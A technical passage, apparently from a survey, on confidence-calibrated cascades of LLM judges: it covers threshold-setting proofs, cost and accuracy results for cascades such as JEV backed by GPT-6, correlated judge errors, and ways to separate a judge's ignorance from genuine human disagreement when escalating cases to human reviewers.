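The second judge receives only the cases that the first one declined, which are harder than average, so it matters that the accepted cases are removed before its threshold is set. A threshold set on all the cases would tend to be too loose for the harder ones.

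To see why the whole cascade keeps the limit, let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the true disagreement rates among the verdicts accepted from each judge, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ the judges' shares of all accepted verdicts. Then

R(cascade) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ ≤ the largest of R₁, R₂ and R₃

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the cascade stays within the limit whenever all three judges do. Each judge exceeds it with probability at most δ/3, so the chance that at least one does is at most δ. This bound holds even if the judges make the same mistakes.

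One step in the proof is not quite rigorous. The second judge's calibration cases include those just below the first judge's threshold, where the search stopped because the first judge disagreed with people too often, so the calibration set is not quite a random sample of declined cases. Since judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases, this should usually make the second threshold a little stricter than necessary.

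Dividing δ among the judges means that each one needs more calibration cases. With a 10% error limit, a threshold with no disagreements needs at least 33 accepted cases instead of 22. Later judges also have fewer cases to calibrate on. In Jung and colleagues' test on TL;DR summaries, with 500 calibration cases, the first two judges would each accept about 79 cases and the third about 121, leaving about 221 undecided. A judge that accepts 79 cases can disagree with people on at most two of them, instead of the four allowed for a single judge with all of δ.

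### What the 2024 cascade achieved

Jung and colleagues built a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order, and measured confidence with Simulated Annotators. It met its target in just over 90% of runs on each dataset, as shown in the comparison of threshold rules. The table shows the cascade's average coverage and each judge's share of the accepted verdicts.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Coverage |
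|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 28.3% | 28.2% | 43.5% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 23.7% | 58.8% | 17.5% | 63.2% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 49.3% | 21.8% | 28.9% | 42.6% |

The weaker judges gave more than half of the accepted verdicts on every dataset. Relying on them only works with calibrated thresholds. When Jung and colleagues set each judge's threshold equal to the target, the cascade met the target in none of the TL;DR runs, while GPT-4 alone with the same rule met it in 42%. Mistral-7B was so overconfident that it supplied 60% of the cascade's accepted verdicts.

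The savings depended heavily on the target. With one prompt per judge instead of five, and a target of 85% on Chatbot Arena, the cascade cost 65.5% as much as running GPT-4 on every case. But it gave a verdict on only 60.9% of the cases, so each accepted verdict cost about 8% more than one from GPT-4. The cascade's verdicts agreed with people more often, at 85.2% against 77.8% for GPT-4. Using five prompts per judge raised coverage by only 2.3 points and made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as a single pass of GPT-4.

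At a target of 80%, coverage was 77.6% and the reported cost was 21.5% of GPT-4's. That cost looks too low, because the 22.4% of cases left undecided must all have reached GPT-4 too. A cascade that used the open model Mixtral-8×7B instead of GPT-4 still reached 80.3% agreement, with 68.3% coverage, at 12.6% of GPT-4's cost.

### When a cascade saves money

For two judges, the expected cost per case is

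expected cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the judges' costs per case and e is the share of cases that the first judge escalates. A third judge adds e × e₂ × c₃, where e₂ is the share of its cases that the second judge passes on. A case that every judge declines incurs all these costs and still has no verdict.

A two-judge cascade is cheaper than running the stronger judge on everything if

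e < 1 − c₁ ÷ c₂

If the first judge costs a tenth as much as the second, the cascade breaks even when it escalates 90% of cases. If the first judge costs half as much but the operator runs it on each pair in both orders, the two judges cost the same per pair and the cascade cannot save money.

JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, so asking it twice about each of 1,000 pairs costs $0.088, compared with $12.18 for one GPT-6 verdict on each. The cascade therefore saves money if JEV escalates fewer than 99.3% of pairs, and the saving depends almost entirely on how many it can settle. GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.39 per 1,000 judgments, which lowers the break-even escalation rate to 93.6%. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, it escalated 91.9% of pairs, and the cascade saved less than 2% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone.

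The formula assumes that running the stronger judge costs no more on escalated cases than on others. Escalated cases often cost more, because providers charge by the token and hard cases can be longer or require more reasoning. If an escalated case costs k times the average, the second term becomes e × k × c₂.

### JEV backed by GPT-6

Li and colleagues tested this arrangement on 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the system accepted its verdict if its average confidence was at least 0.9. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing JEV's output, and its verdict was final. The researchers had chosen the threshold using 96 other pairs and fixed it before looking at any results on the 1,610.

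| | RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | JudgeBench (270 pairs) | All 1,610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Cascade | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Pairs escalated | 24.8% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Share of JEV's errors escalated | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| Fee, as a share of GPT-6's | 26.7% | 66.8% | 41.4% |

The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.7. A cascade can beat its own strongest judge because the two judges err on different cases:

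gain over GPT-6 = (accepted pairs that only JEV gets right − accepted pairs that only GPT-6 gets right) ÷ all pairs

Here the cascade matched the labels on 15 more pairs than GPT-6 did, with 17 more on RewardBench and 2 fewer on JudgeBench. The RewardBench gain may be partly an artefact of the labels, since humans who rechecked disputed pairs agreed with GPT-6 more often than the labels did. The evidence that the cascade roughly matches GPT-6 at well under half the fee is stronger than the evidence that it beats GPT-6.

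The cascade sent only 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, yet it cost 41.4% as much as having GPT-6 judge every pair. JEV's own calls account for only about one point of the difference. Most of it arises because JudgeBench supplied 35% of the escalated pairs but 17% of all pairs, and the fees imply that GPT-6 costs nearly three times as much on a JudgeBench pair as on a RewardBench pair. Within each benchmark, the cascade's cost as a share of GPT-6's fee is only two points above the share of pairs escalated. Overall, the average escalated pair cost about 1.3 times as much as the average pair, so an operator who budgets by the number of escalations would underestimate the bill.

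Escalating by confidence also needs to be more accurate than escalating the same number of cases at random, which saves just as much money. In a wider comparison on 4,850 judgments, a confidence threshold of 0.9 gave 90.2% accuracy, while random escalation at the same expected cost gave 89.0%. GPT-6 alone scored 90.0%.

After seeing the results, Li and colleagues applied the same threshold rule to other first judges, keeping GPT-6 as the second. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each cascade and GPT-6, in percentage points, and each cascade's fee as a share of GPT-6's. The fees exclude hardware costs for Qwen3.5 and the reward model Skywork, which both ran locally.

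| First judge | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench fee | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | +1.3 | 27% | −0.7 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.1 | 62% | −0.7 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +1.2 | 16% | −7.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.5 | 14% | −4.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +0.3 | 45% | −0.4 | 81% |
| Skywork V2 8B | +2.8 | 22% | −6.7 | 66% |

The cheapest cascades on RewardBench did badly on JudgeBench because their first judges accepted too many wrong verdicts on harder questions. JEV was the only first judge here that stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both benchmarks while saving at least 30% on each. Six open decision models now match JEV's accuracy to within sampling error and may do as well, but nobody has yet tested them in this cascade.

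### Choosing a threshold from about 100 labels

Li and colleagues use a different safety target from Jung and colleagues. They limit how much accuracy the cascade may lose compared with GPT-6, rather than how often accepted verdicts disagree with people. For each labelled pair, let d be +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. With a tolerance of two points, there are two ways to test a threshold:

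point estimate: mean of d ≥ −0.02

lower confidence bound: mean of d − 1.645 × s ÷ √n ≥ −0.02

Here, s is the standard deviation of d, and n is the number of labelled pairs. In both cases the operator chooses the loosest threshold that passes.

The point estimate, like the loosest threshold that fits the calibration set, leaves no margin for sampling error. In the simulations with JEV and GPT-6 described earlier, it chose a threshold that lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels. With 96 labels, the lower bound did so in about 5% of draws. The 1,610-pair test used the point estimate, which worked with GPT-6 as the second judge but failed with GPT-5.6 Sol. With Sol, it picked a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from that benchmark.

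A later sample of 100 pairs shows the difference between the tests. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade got two pairs wrong that GPT-6 got right, and none right that GPT-6 got wrong. The mean difference in accuracy was −0.02, which just passed the first test. The standard deviation was 0.14, so the lower bound was −0.02 − 0.023 = −0.043, and the threshold failed the second test. At 0.95, the cascade got no pairs wrong that GPT-6 got right, so it passed.

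The lower bound is still approximate. If the cascade and GPT-6 never differ in the sample, s is zero and the formula gives a loss of zero with no margin of error. But a cascade that loses three points overall, with no gains to offset them, would still lose none of 100 sampled pairs about 5% of the time. An exact binomial test would need 149 pairs without a loss to rule out a loss above two points with 95% confidence.

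### A live test on harder pairs

In the first test, Li and colleagues combined verdicts they had collected separately. They then ran the same cascade live on 510 of those pairs. It escalated 46.5% of them and scored 92.5%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6, at 57% of GPT-6's fee. The median time per pair fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27, but the slowest pairs took almost as long as before because an escalated pair has to wait for both judges.

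The next test used new material where JEV was known to be weak, and its protocol was fixed before any model was called. The material consisted of PPE pairs with one verifiably correct answer and one incorrect answer, and JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. For each set, the lower-bound rule determined a threshold from 100 labelled pairs, and the cascade ran on the rest.

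| Pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee, as a share of GPT-6's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Both (570) | – | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The exact match with GPT-6 is partly luck, since the 95% interval runs from 0.7 points worse to 0.7 better. More importantly, because the first judge was weak, the rule escalated 74% of the pairs instead of accepting that judge's errors. The saving shrank to a quarter of the fee, and the median time fell only from 1.91 to 1.87 seconds. The old threshold of 0.9 would have cost 62% of GPT-6's fee and lost half a point. A threshold of 0.8 would have lost three points.

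So other operators can't expect to reproduce the 41% from the first test, because the cost depends on the workload. Two sets of a hundred labels were enough to find thresholds that suited the two workloads tested.

### Judges that share their confident errors

A cascade cannot correct an error if the first judge is confident, and escalation does not help if the next judge makes the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that this happens often. They had judges rate essays, dialogues and other texts on single criteria, such as grammar, and compared the results with human ratings.

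Three cheaper-tier language models judged 84 cases that JEV had got wrong, its 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. The expected rate if the errors were independent was 50.3%, estimated from how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same human rating. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of JEV's errors. The cheaper-tier models repeated 86.5% of the errors from the Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, against an expected 47.9%.

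As a result, cascades added little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch chose thresholds on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. With JEV first and the cheaper-tier models as fallbacks, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points and did worse than that judge on six of nine datasets. Even choosing thresholds using the test answers gained at most 2.0 points. But on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much.

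Li and colleagues accept this limit but argue that a cascade is still worth having because it keeps the stronger judge's accuracy at a lower cost. The formula for the gain over GPT-6 supports them. A pair that both judges get wrong doesn't affect the gain, so accepting JEV's verdict on it loses no accuracy compared with asking GPT-6.

They also found that GPT-6 could repair many errors. On JudgeBench, it correctly judged 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. This is compatible with Rao and Callison-Burch's result because they selected confident errors, while most of JEV's JudgeBench errors came with low confidence. JudgeBench also has answers that a reasoning model can work out, whereas essay ratings depend partly on conventions that the judges may not know. Most of the confident errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's sample came from cases where the human raters disagreed, so some of them may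 not be clear errors.

The two studies agree closely on the most confident verdicts. In Li and colleagues' pooled data, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts a confidence of 1, and about 51 of them were wrong. GPT-6 and JEV were right or wrong together on all but two of these cases, so GPT-6 shared at least 49 of the 51 errors, again about 96%. Some of these are probably errors in the labels. The rest would remain at any threshold. A rule that measures the cascade against GPT-6 would not count them as a loss, but Jung and colleagues' rule does, because it compares accepted verdicts with human labels.

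### Choosing judges by what they add

Shared errors suggest choosing the next judge for what it contributes beyond the judges already used, instead of for its overall accuracy. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, give a way to measure this on labelled cases. For a panel S, they look at every combination of verdicts, such as "A, A, B", and use the average label for that combination as the prediction. The value of adding judge j is the drop in mean squared error:

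gain(j) = error(S) − error(S with j added)

The operator adds the judge with the largest gain after accounting for cost, and repeats until no gain exceeds a threshold. The operator then runs the same search within each group of cases to find judges worth calling only for that group. A judge that duplicates the panel has no gain, so it is never called, however accurate it is alone.

LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following pairs, is the best case for the method. It includes ordinary pairs and several kinds designed to mislead judges. With seven judges available, the selected plan had these results against the alternatives (lower error is better):

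| Method | Mean squared error | Judge calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence cascade | 0.211 | 2.52 |
| Zhu and colleagues' plan | 0.188 | 3.46 |
| The same plan, stricter stopping threshold | 0.183 | 2.00 |
| All seven judges, best way of combining them | 0.180 | 7.00 |

When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge, their plan stayed the same. The cascade made 3.80 calls instead of 2.52 with no benefit, because it sometimes escalated to a copy.

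The advantage isn't general, since on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary cascade had a slightly lower error at about the same cost. The LLMBar result also depends on knowing each pair's type before choosing the judge, and real cases aren't labelled as misleading. The choice of specialist was also unstable, and typical pairings of judge and group appeared in only five or six of ten random splits. The test for duplicates is probably the most useful part for an operator, who can run it on the same labelled cases used to set thresholds.

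### A second look with web evidence

Giving the judge new information can also make the second verdict differ from the first. When the judge is unsure whether a factual answer is correct, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches the web and adds the top three results to the prompt. Badshah and colleagues tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows coverage with and without the search stage, at an error limit of 20%, for judges of answers by Qwen3-8B.

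| Judge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% → 91% | 1% → 14% | 4% → 100% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 100% | 7% → 82% | 3% → 100% | 5% → 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 15% → 100% | 35% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 100% | 22% → 83% | 21% → 100% | 40% → 85% |

These are large gains, but an error limit of 20% is lenient. With a limit of 5%, no combination of judge and dataset reached more than 21% coverage, even with search. In 14% to 29% of cases, the judge was less certain after reading the search results. The second threshold is meant to catch these cases.

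The system tries every pair of thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most calibration cases while its upper bound stays within the limit. The proof covers only a pair fixed in advance. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, so some may pass by luck. The method is supposed to give a safe result for 95% of calibration sets. The average error stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, dataset and answering model, but an average can't show whether the 95% figure holds. Badshah and colleagues also describe a version with a Bonferroni correction. It would be less wasteful to follow Jung and colleagues' procedure, setting the first threshold and then setting the second on the declined cases only, with half of δ for each.

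The joint search for thresholds also ignores cost. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could have accepted more than 80% of cases without the web and stayed within the 20% limit. Because the joint search maximizes coverage, it picked a pair of thresholds at which the model accepted only 45% of cases without the web. An operator who pays for each web search could instead choose the cheapest pair that reaches the coverage they need.

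Search results change over time, which could invalidate a threshold set on older pages. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two datasets after about three months. On a scale where 1 means identical, ignoring order, the overlap between the old and new top three pages was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. The average error with the old thresholds still stayed within every limit, and coverage changed by at most about six points.

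## Telling a judge's ignorance from human disagreement

When the last judge in a cascade is still unsure, the case should go to a person, but one person's verdict settles little if people disagree about the case. Suppose a judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5 in two preference pairs. People are split 50/50 on the first pair, so the judge has predicted their verdicts exactly. On the second, 95% of people prefer answer A, which the judge failed to predict. Its confidence is 0.5 on both, so any confidence threshold would escalate both pairs or neither. A reviewer would pick the popular answer to the second pair 19 times out of 20, but would be equally likely to pick either answer to the first.

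The uncertainty about the 95/5 pair is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the judge's ignorance, and more labels or a better judge can reduce it. The uncertainty about the 50/50 pair is aleatoric. It comes from real disagreement among people, so more labels can't remove it. The usual confidence measures don't distinguish between the two. Even Simulated Annotators, which imitates several people, gives a low confidence score both when those people would disagree and when the judge is guessing.

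### What a majority label leaves out

Human labels often hide the difference as well. If an operator keeps only the majority verdict, a pair that splits people 95/5 and one that splits them 55/45 both go into the calibration set as "A". The label on a close pair also depends partly on chance. When people are split 60/40, two panels of five annotators will reach opposite majorities 43% of the time.

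Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration against majority labels is the wrong goal when people disagree about the labels. They imagine an oracle that predicts the exact share of people who choose each label. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But where people are split 70/30, its confidence is 0.7, and the 0.3 gap counts as error under expected calibration error (ECE). The oracle's score would improve only if its predicted shares were less accurate.

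They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On one part of the data, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on the task, had an ECE of 0.14, although it matched the majority only 74% of the time. The dataset exaggerates the problem, because its creators picked sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

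As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted shares with the human shares case by case. The strictest of their three measures is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |predicted share of label − human share of label|

A prediction of 90/10 for a 70/30 case has a distance of 0.2. The other two measures compare the entropies and the order of the labels. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It made both very bad and nearly perfect predictions rarer.

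Majority labels are still useful despite this argument, but the probability that a verdict matches the majority is different from the share of people who agree with it, so one number can't represent both. If people are split 70/30 on a case, a perfectly informed judge should be 70% confident of matching one random annotator, 84% confident of matching the majority of five, and almost certain of matching the majority of 100. An operator therefore has to know how many people's judgments each label is based on. Jung and colleagues had only one annotation per pair for Chatbot Arena and Auto-J. With such labels, even a perfect judge can't reach 90% agreement on pairs that split people 70/30.

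### Splitting the uncertainty in two

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates a judge's ignorance from human disagreement without access to the judge's internals. The judge predicts what share of people would choose each label. A small statistical model then uses labels the operator already has to estimate how far to trust that prediction.

The model expresses its belief about the true shares as a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of shares. One can think of it as a tally of votes. The judge's prediction q̂ enters the tally as λ imaginary votes, where λ is the trust weight, and real labels c count as one vote each:

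α = λ × q̂ + c

The total number of votes is α₀ = λ + n, where n is the number of real labels. The best estimate of the shares is m = α ÷ α₀. If the judge predicts 50/50 with a trust of λ = 2, the tally starts at one vote for each answer. One real vote for A makes the tally two to one and raises the estimate for A from 50% to 67%. With a trust of 20, the same vote would raise it only to 52%.

Trust can vary from case to case. Lail's formula for it is

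log λ = β₀ + β · z

where z holds features of the case, such as how similar it is to cases that already have labels, how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and the judge's stated confidence. Fitting picks the coefficients that make the existing labels most probable. Trust comes out high where labels scatter around the judge's predictions only as much as chance allows, and low where they stray further.

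Fitting λ requires some cases with two or more labels. The probability of a single label is the share that the judge predicted for it, whatever the value of λ, so datasets with one vote per pair, like the Chatbot Arena data, can't be used to fit λ.

Once the model has α, total uncertainty splits exactly in two:

entropy of m = expected entropy of the true shares + information that one more label would give about them

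The expected entropy is the aleatoric part, and the information from one more label is the epistemic part. The aleatoric part has a closed formula, in which ψ is the digamma function, a standard function in statistical software:

aleatoric part = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ mⱼ × ψ(αⱼ + 1)

The next table shows the calculations for the judge's 50/50 prediction under high trust, low trust, and low trust with ten real labels added. Entropies are in nats.

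| Case | Votes in the tally | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust of 20, no labels | 10 to 10 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| Trust of 2, no labels | 1 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Trust of 2, labels 9 to 1 | 10 to 2 | 0.451 | 0.412 | 0.038 |

Total entropy is the same in the top two rows, so a system that escalates by total entropy gives them equal priority. The epistemic part is eight times as large under low trust. Lail also derives the expected drop in squared error from one more label, which is (1 − Σ mⱼ²) ÷ (α₀ + 1)². This drop is 49 times as large in the low-trust case.

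In simulations built to satisfy the model's assumptions, Lail gave cases equal trust but different numbers of existing labels, from 0 to 10. Ranking by total entropy then achieved about two thirds of the error reduction possible with the best choice of cases, while ranking by epistemic uncertainty achieved almost all of it. When the cases also had equal numbers of labels, the two rankings did equally well.

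### A test with loaded dice

Nobody knows exactly what share of people would choose each label for a real preference pair, so Lail first used dice. He gave a judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked how 100 rolls of each would turn out. Each roll stands for one annotator's label, and the die's bias stands for how people are split. The descriptions had four grades, ranging from no information to strong information about the die. The model also saw up to ten actual rolls of each die.

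The two estimates tracked what they were supposed to track. Here a correlation of 1 would mean an identical ranking of the dice, and 0 no relation:

| Estimate | Correlation with true disagreement | Correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic part | 0.08 | 0.66 |

As the number of revealed rolls grew, the epistemic part fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The aleatoric part stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

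This is a favourable test, because Lail's model received the grade of each description as an input. The grade indicates almost directly how much information the judge had, and an operator with real cases has no such label. Total entropy also tracked error nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.57, because this judge predicted equal shares whenever it lacked information. On dice, the choice between the two rankings made no measurable difference to the value of escalating.

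Using the judge's stated confidence was worse than ignoring it. Error in the next table is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true shares. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the distance that Baan and colleagues use.

| Description of the die | Judge's error | Stated confidence, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak (only that the die is weighted) | 0.54 | 0.4 |
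| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

With no description, the judge presumably treated the die as fair, and its confidence was high. Telling it that the die was weighted removed nearly all its confidence but left its error the same. With a strong description, its predictions were almost perfect, yet its confidence was only 14.8. These figures come from a single prompt design. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities for its own verdicts do rank errors well, but a judge's confidence in a verdict differs from its confidence in a prediction about a population, and good results on one don't imply good results on the other.

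### A test on real disagreement

Lail then had the judge predict how annotators had voted on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Its average error was 0.458, about three times the 0.158 difference between two random halves of the annotators, and its stated confidence averaged 90.3. The error is 0.229 on the scale used by Baan and colleagues, whose temperature-scaled RoBERTa had an error of 0.22 on part of the same dataset in 2022. The judge, a much newer and larger model, therefore did no better at predicting how people's votes split.

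Each pair started with between 0 and 10 human labels. Lail then compared several rules for choosing which 10% of pairs to send to annotators for more labels, measuring how much error the new labels removed in total.

| Rule for choosing cases | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic part | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
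| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest total entropy, existing labels included | 6.9 |

Epistemic ranking removed 83% more error than entropy ranking for the same number of escalated cases, but entropy ranking did no better than choosing at random. Escalating the cases with the fewest existing labels first did practically as well as using the full model. The difference was 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1. The 83% also comes from an exploratory comparison. Lail had planned to test the expected value of one label, and its advantage over entropy was 4.5, with an interval that includes zero.

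The fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, at about five votes, perhaps because short sentence pairs are all about equally familiar to the judge. This explains the tie, since with trust constant, cases differ only in the number of labels they already have. Total entropy with the labels included did worst because it favours cases whose labels have already split, where another label adds least.

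This limits what an operator can take from the experiment. New cases in an escalation system normally arrive with no human labels. If trust is also constant, every case has the same number of votes in its tally, and the epistemic ranking is nearly identical to the entropy ranking. The method can then help only where the judge is much more reliable on some cases than on others and the features reveal which. Lail says that no public dataset has both that variation and enough labels to measure it. The lesson for a half-labelled dataset is more useful and costs less to apply, since it is to collect the next labels for the cases that have the fewest.

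### Do judges abstain where people disagree?

Jung and colleagues checked whether their cascade tends to abstain when people disagree. They had three to five qualified annotators judge each of 600 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. With the target agreement set at 90%, the share of annotators who sided with the majority averaged 0.902 on pairs where the cascade gave a verdict and 0.815 on pairs where it abstained. A gap of that size would almost never arise by chance. The two groups of pairs did not differ significantly in the relative length of the answers or in how many words the answers shared.

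Jung and colleagues take this as reassurance that the judges abstain on cases that people also find subjective, and not because of some superficial feature. But if people disagree on the abstained cases, escalation sends reviewers the cases that their verdicts settle least. A randomly chosen member of these panels would have contradicted the panel's majority 18.5% of the time, before counting reviewers' plain mistakes.

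How much of the abstention reflects human disagreement depends on how we read the 0.815 average majority share for abstained pairs, which is closer to coin-flipping than it looks. Some answer always gets the most votes, so even if every annotator flipped a coin, the average share would be 0.75 with three annotators and 0.69 with four or five. If some abstained pairs were pure coin flips and the rest were as clear as the accepted pairs, roughly half would be coin flips. On the other half, people would largely agree and the judges would have failed to find the answer, so a human reviewer would be worth paying for. It is equally possible that nearly all the abstained pairs are mildly contested, because the averages are consistent with both explanations.

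Individual cases show that a judge's confidence is only loosely linked to human agreement. Mistral-7B, one of the cascade's judges, confidently chose between two summaries of a post about getting a first credit card, although only 60% of the annotators preferred the same summary. The cascade abstained on a pair of jokes about programmers, although 75% of the annotators preferred the same joke.

### When one rater accepts two answers

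A single person can also be undecided between ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. Most rating tasks make people pick one option, which discards information that matters for checking a judge.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic, and 30 choose "toxic" and 70 "not toxic". The 70 may all think "toxic" is wrong, or 30 of them may think either answer is defensible. The votes are the same in both cases, but in the second case 60 people accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating. A website that hides comments when at least half of raters accept that label should hide the comment in the second case, but it would show the comment if it used only the votes.

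Undecided raters who must choose one label have to break the tie, and a judge may break it differently. If undecided people usually choose "not toxic" and an undecided judge usually chooses "toxic", their labels will often differ even though both are undecided. Another judge may score well only because it breaks ties as people do. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters and judges to mark every option they find reasonable, and compare those sets. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the usual forced-choice comparison performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by comparing sets.

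That figure is the worst case, and it partly depends on an assumption. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the sets by assuming a probability that someone who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. An operator can measure this probability by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. A sample of 200 cases worked well in Guerdan and colleagues' experiments.

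*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the work, simulated how many ratings an operator needs. Going from one rating per case to three improved the choice of judge more than any change to the agreement measure did. With an added option such as "maybe", for people who find both answers reasonable, one rating per case did as well as three without it. Part of what looks like irreducible disagreement is therefore a fault in the question, which a better question can remove but more labels can't.

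### Judges trained to predict the spread

An operator who wants to know how people would split on a question can train the judge to predict it. Models do this poorly without such training. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment, and compared the entropy of the models' answers with that of human annotators' labels. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small RoBERTa model trained on human labels from the same dataset. Raising the temperature brought the models' label shares closer to the human ones but did little to improve GPT-5.4 mini's ability to tell contested comments from clear ones.

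Naming emotions is a different task from grading answers. Each comment also had only three to five annotators, so the human entropies are noisy, which lowers every correlation. The trained model still has a large advantage. Corrections fitted afterwards to the untrained models' outputs closed at most 14% of the gap to the human shares.

Two methods apply this kind of training to judges. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains the judge to match the distribution of human ratings instead of a single correct score. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reads the judge's probability for each possible rating and adjusts the activations at one layer, without changing the judge's weights, so that the probabilities move towards the shares of annotators who gave each rating.

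Such a judge should be better at recognising pairs that split people 50/50. But when it predicts 50/50, the operator still can't tell whether the prediction is well founded, because a model trained on the spread of human judgments can be as wrong about an unfamiliar case as any other model. In Lail's terms, the training improves q̂ but provides no information about λ.

### What to do with a contested case

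Before treating a case as contested, the operator has to check that people disagree about it, and a few extra raters are usually enough. Five raters would be unanimous 77% of the time on the 95/5 pair, but only 6% of the time on the 50/50 pair. Measuring the split precisely takes many more. With five raters, the margin of error on an even split is roughly 44 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 takes about 100 raters. That expense makes sense for a small test set that an organisation will use for years, but rarely for a stream of daily cases.

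Once the split is clear, the most faithful option is to report the share of people who prefer each answer. If 55% of people prefer a new model's answer on each of 100 pairs, majority labels give the model 100 wins out of 100, even though only a slight majority preferred it each time. Leaderboards and training data can use the shares directly, without anyone deciding who is right.

Rewriting the rubric is better when people disagree because they read the question differently. Raters asked which answer is more "helpful" may disagree because some reward detail and others brevity, and an instruction on length could lead them to agree. But the operator then has to label new cases and calibrate again. If raters understand the question in the same way and still differ, a stricter rubric will produce agreement only by imposing one side's answer.

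Some systems have to act even when raters disagree. A website, for example, must either show a comment or hide it, and the distribution of ratings alone doesn't determine which. Guerdan and colleagues treat the share of raters needed to hide a comment as a policy decision, which data about raters can't settle. Someone with the authority to set policy has to choose that share or rule on the contested cases one by one. The calibration labels should then come from the same authority, because a threshold set using ordinary annotators' votes guarantees agreement only with ordinary annotators.

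## How reliable human reviewers are on escalated cases

Escalating a case to a person helps only if that person gets it right more often than the judge would have. The error rate of the finished set of verdicts is

total error = coverage × selective risk + escalated share × reviewers' error on escalated cases

Suppose a system accepts 70% of an AI judge's verdicts and sends the other 30% of cases to human reviewers. If 5% of the accepted verdicts and 20% of the reviewers' decisions are wrong, the accepted verdicts add 3.5 percentage points of error and the reviewers add 6, for a total error rate of 9.5%. Even a threshold that guaranteed no errors among the accepted verdicts would leave the 6 points from the reviewers.

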